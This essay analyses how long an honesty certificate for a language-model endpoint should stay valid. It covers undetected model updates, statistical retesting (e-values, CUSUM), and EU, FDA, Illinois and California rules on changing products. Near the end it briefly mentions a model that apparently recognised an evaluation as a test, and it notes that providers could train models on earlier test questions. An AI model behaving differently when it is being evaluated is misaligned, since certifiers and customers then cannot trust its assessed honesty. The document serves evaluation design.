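How long a monitored certificate can be trusted depends on how often the monitor misses a change. The measured rate counts only changes that a monitor caught, so it can't be used to estimate this. If one change went unnoticed for every four detected, unnoticed changes would occur 0.215 times a year, and confidence would fall below 95% after 87 days without an alarm. Nobody has measured the real proportion on commercial endpoints. A monitored certificate should therefore also expire, though later than an unmonitored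 one.

The certifier can also ask a few new honesty questions every day and end the certificate if the answers become less honest. This *continuous sampling* measures honesty itself, which is what customers care about, so harmless changes don't end the certificate, and it can detect a harmful change that a monitor missed. But it is slow because dishonest answers are rare, and it can easily miss a substitution that affects only certain subjects or a tiny share of requests.

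These rules work best together. A certificate could expire on a fixed date, or earlier if there is an announcement, alarm or bad sample.

### The cost of testing again

Suppose the certifier wants to know whether the rate of dishonest answers has risen from p₁ to p₂. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, counting errors in both directions, and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, each of the two tests needs about

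n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

questions. For a rise from 1% to 3%, this is 7.85 × 0.039/0.0004, or about 765.

| Rise in dishonest answers | Questions in each test |
|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 280 |
| 1% to 3% | 765 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.4% to 0.9% | 4,050 |

The last row uses Kaplan's example of a result that is hard to interpret, a reported rise from 0.4% to 0.9%. A typical honesty test is much too small to determine whether such a rise is real.

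A certifier who ran a 765-question test every 22 days would ask nearly 13,000 questions a year. With 0.86 alarms a year, a certifier who tested only after an alarm would ask about 660 a year on average. This reduction is the main practical argument for monitoring, where the endpoint allows it.

Asking the same questions each time would make the comparison more precise, because some questions tempt almost any model to lie and others hardly any. Kaplan cites a 2025 paper by Wang in which such paired comparisons were several times more powerful. But a provider could train the model on questions from earlier tests. To detect this, the certifier could repeat half the questions and replace the other half. If the model did much better on the old ones, that would suggest the provider had trained on them.

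The sample sizes also depend on correct standard errors. According to Kaplan, a 2026 study by Messing found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. A certifier who made that mistake would think a test had a false-alarm rate of 5% when the true rate was between 24% and 43%.

The rate of dishonest answers may have risen even if a repeat test finds no significant rise. For example, if both tests find eight dishonest answers in 765, the results are still compatible with a rise of about one percentage point, which would double the rate. Kaplan's method always gives the size of the change that could have gone unnoticed, and a certifier who renews a certificate should report it too.

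To renew a certificate, the certifier only has to show that the current system meets the bound, not compare it with the earlier one. Three hundred new questions with no dishonest answers would be enough to renew a bound of 1%. But a system that lies in 0.3% of its answers, well within the bound, would pass that test only 41% of the time. With 1,000 questions, the certifier can accept up to four dishonest answers and still support the same bound. The same system would then pass 82% of the time, so a provider with an honest model should prefer the longer test.

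### Checking at any time without false alarms

Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. If a certifier runs an independent test every month with a 5% false-alarm rate, an endpoint that never changes has a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year. The problem is worse with continuous sampling, because the certifier may check the results every day and stop as soon as they look bad.

Statisticians have a solution that works like a bet. The certifier starts with an imaginary £1 and bets that the rate of dishonest answers is above the certified bound. The odds are set so that the bet can't be expected to make money if the bound holds. For a bound of 1% and a suspected rate of 3%, the certifier does the following after each answer:

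- After a dishonest answer, multiply the money by 0.03/0.01, or 3.
- After an honest answer, multiply it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98.

If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99), which is 1. At any lower rate, it is below 1. The running total is an *e-value*, a number that averages at most 1 if the claim under test is true. By Ville's inequality, if the claim is true, the chance that the total *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the certifier looks. The certifier can withdraw the certificate as soon as the total reaches 20 and keep the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

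If four of the first 100 answers are dishonest, the total is about £11 and the certifier carries on. With five, it is about £35 and the certificate ends. If the true rate is 3% from the beginning, the total reaches £20 after about 260 questions on average. A single test of the same 1% bound would need roughly as many questions, so the freedom to look at any time costs little here. (The figure of 765 is higher because that test compares two uncertain rates.)

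The certifier has to choose the suspected rate in advance, and a bad choice can make the test miss a real increase. A bet on 3% loses money over time if the true rate is below about 1.8%, so a rise to 1.5% would probably never trigger an alarm. The certifier can reduce this risk by dividing the £1 among several bets, for example on rates of 1.5%, 3% and 10%, and adding up the results.

The bet also works badly if the model changes after a long honest period. After 300 honest answers in a row, the £1 has shrunk to about a fifth of a penny, so if the model suddenly starts lying, the bet has to recover that loss before it can reach £20. *CUSUM* charts, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoid this problem because their score never falls below its starting point. Chauvin and colleagues suggest them as a possible improvement to log probability tracking, and the charts would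 also suit honesty questions.

In the same example, the CUSUM score starts at zero. It rises by 1.10, the logarithm of 3, after each dishonest answer and falls by 0.02 after each honest one, but never below zero. If the alarm is set at 9.2, false alarms are at least 10,000 questions apart on average, as long as the rate of dishonest answers stays at or below 1%. If the rate jumps to 3%, the alarm takes roughly 650 questions to go off. At ten questions a day, that is about two months, with a false alarm at most once every 2.7 years on average. At 50 a day, the certifier would notice the jump within two weeks but could have a false alarm every 200 days on average. The chance of a false alarm is no longer capped at 5%, because a chart that runs long enough will eventually raise one.

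### How the law treats products that change

Regulators already certify products that change after approval. The rules below show different ways to decide how long a certificate lasts, though none of them concerns the honesty of language models.

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules, which cover "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I), or because it has a sensitive use, such as hiring (Annex III). Some of these systems need a certificate from a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved. According to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 44*, a certificate lasts at most five years for Annex I systems and four for Annex III systems. The provider can ask for an extension, which requires a new assessment. If the notified body finds that a system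 no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline.

The European Commission's *Article 43* also requires a new assessment before the term ends whenever the provider makes a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Recital 128*, which explains the rule, describes this as any change that may affect whether the system complies with the Act, such as a new operating system or software architecture, or a new intended purpose. Changes to a system that continues to learn after release don't count if the provider planned them in advance, described them in the technical documentation and, according to the wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 128*, had them assessed at the time of the original assessment.

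Few AI systems will have a four-year certificate. In seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including hiring and education, the provider assesses its own system without a notified body. Systems in the eighth area, biometrics, can need a certificate, but usually only when the provider hasn't fully applied the official technical standards.

The EU's July 2026 amendment to the Act (Council of the European Union, 2026) rewrites Article 43's paragraph on regulated products but does not change the rules on terms and substantial modifications. It also makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for any third-party assessment of a high-risk system outside Annex I when one company provides both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. The AI Office must delegate the tests to notified bodies, which act on the Commission's behalf. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the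 amendment delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I, so it will be some time before anyone knows how notified bodies treat an updated language model.

American law on medical devices takes a similar approach to planned changes. Since 2022, it has explicitly allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what the risks are. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

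Illinois will require annual independent audits that examine the AI developer rather than a model. The requirement begins a year after the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) explains that the auditor assesses the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out its safety framework. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. A new model doesn't make such an audit out of date, because the company's procedures can stay the same.

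According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law separately requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, including a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. But the law doesn't define "substantially", as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out. A developer could reasonably decide that a new system prompt or a lower reasoning setting doesn't qualify, so a certifier can't rely on these reports to reveal every change that might affect honesty.

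California's SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, sets no validity period and has no rule for when a model changes. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows that the law requires a state agency to decide by 2028 how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations", which developers don't have to hire. According to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version would have let private bodies certify models and withdraw the certification. If a model harmed someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, provided the model was certified *at the time of the injury*. A silent update shortly before an injury could therefore have led to a dispute over whether the certificate still covered the model. Under the enacted law, an audit is only relevant evidence and isn't conclusive.

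The EU's four-year certificate term allows for changes to the product, which are likely over that period. At 0.86 changes a year, an endpoint has about a 3% chance of going four years without one. At OpenAI's highest plausible rate, the chance is about 18%. The law lets the provider make changes that don't affect compliance, requires a new assessment after those that might, and allows the notified body to withdraw the certificate. The notified body also examines the provider's documentation and quality management system, so it can judge in advance how the company will handle an update.

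An outside certifier who sees only a model's answers has none of this. The provider decides which changes are substantial, and the certifier may never hear about the rest. Copying the four-year term without the duties that go with it would be a mistake.

A change plan is more useful. Before issuing a certificate, the certifier could ask the provider which changes it expects to make, such as moving to different processors or lowering the numerical precision, and test the model in each of those configurations. The certificate would then stay valid through those changes. If the plan covered three-quarters of all changes, the 95% limit would rise from 22 to 87 days. The plan couldn't cover weights the provider hasn't trained yet, because there would be nothing to test.

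### Terms for four kinds of endpoint

The right term depends mainly on what the customer can find out about the endpoint. The terms below assume that the customer uses the same host, settings and system prompt as the certifier and asks similar questions. They are rough judgements based on the arithmetic above.

| Endpoint | The certificate ends when | Maximum term |
|---|---|---|
| Alias | the provider moves the name to a new version | 2 days if the provider doesn't say which version is in use |
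| Snapshot | the provider announces a change or retires the snapshot | 3 weeks, or 6 weeks at OpenAI |
| Monitored snapshot | the monitor detects a change, the provider announces one, or new honesty questions give bad results | 3 months |
| Attested version | the fingerprint changes | 1 year |

The two-day limit for an alias comes from DeepSeek's cheaper model, whose last two versions were current for 41 and 37 days. If a certifier tests at a random point in a cycle of about 39 days, there is a 5% chance that the next version will arrive within two days. Other providers may update less often. But a two-day certificate is hardly worth issuing. A certifier should instead test a snapshot, if the provider offers one, or publish the alias's result as a dated measurement with no promise about the future.

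A certificate for an ordinary snapshot can last at most three weeks at the average rate of change, assuming every change is harmful. A certifier could defend a longer term by arguing that most changes don't affect honesty. I think that is probably true, but the certificate should then state the assumed value of f so that customers can dispute it.

The three-month limit for a monitored snapshot is based on a guess that the monitor misses one change for every four it catches. The cheapest monitors don't work on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so a certificate for either would have to follow the rule for ordinary snapshots. Regular honesty questions still work on both, but they take weeks to reveal a moderate rise in lying.

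With an attested version, the customer can check the fingerprint at any time, so the certificate doesn't need an expiry date to guard against undetected changes. This works only if the attestation covers the system prompt, filters and routing as well as the weights. A yearly limit is still sensible because customers find new uses for a model, test questions leak, and researchers find new ways to make models lie or to attack secure hardware. Somebody may also discover that the model recognised the original questions as a test. Kaplan mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

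The drawback is that the provider needs a new certificate for every update, which would mean about nine a year at DeepSeek's pace. The certifier can avoid some of this work by listing several fingerprints in one certificate, one for each planned configuration that passed the test.
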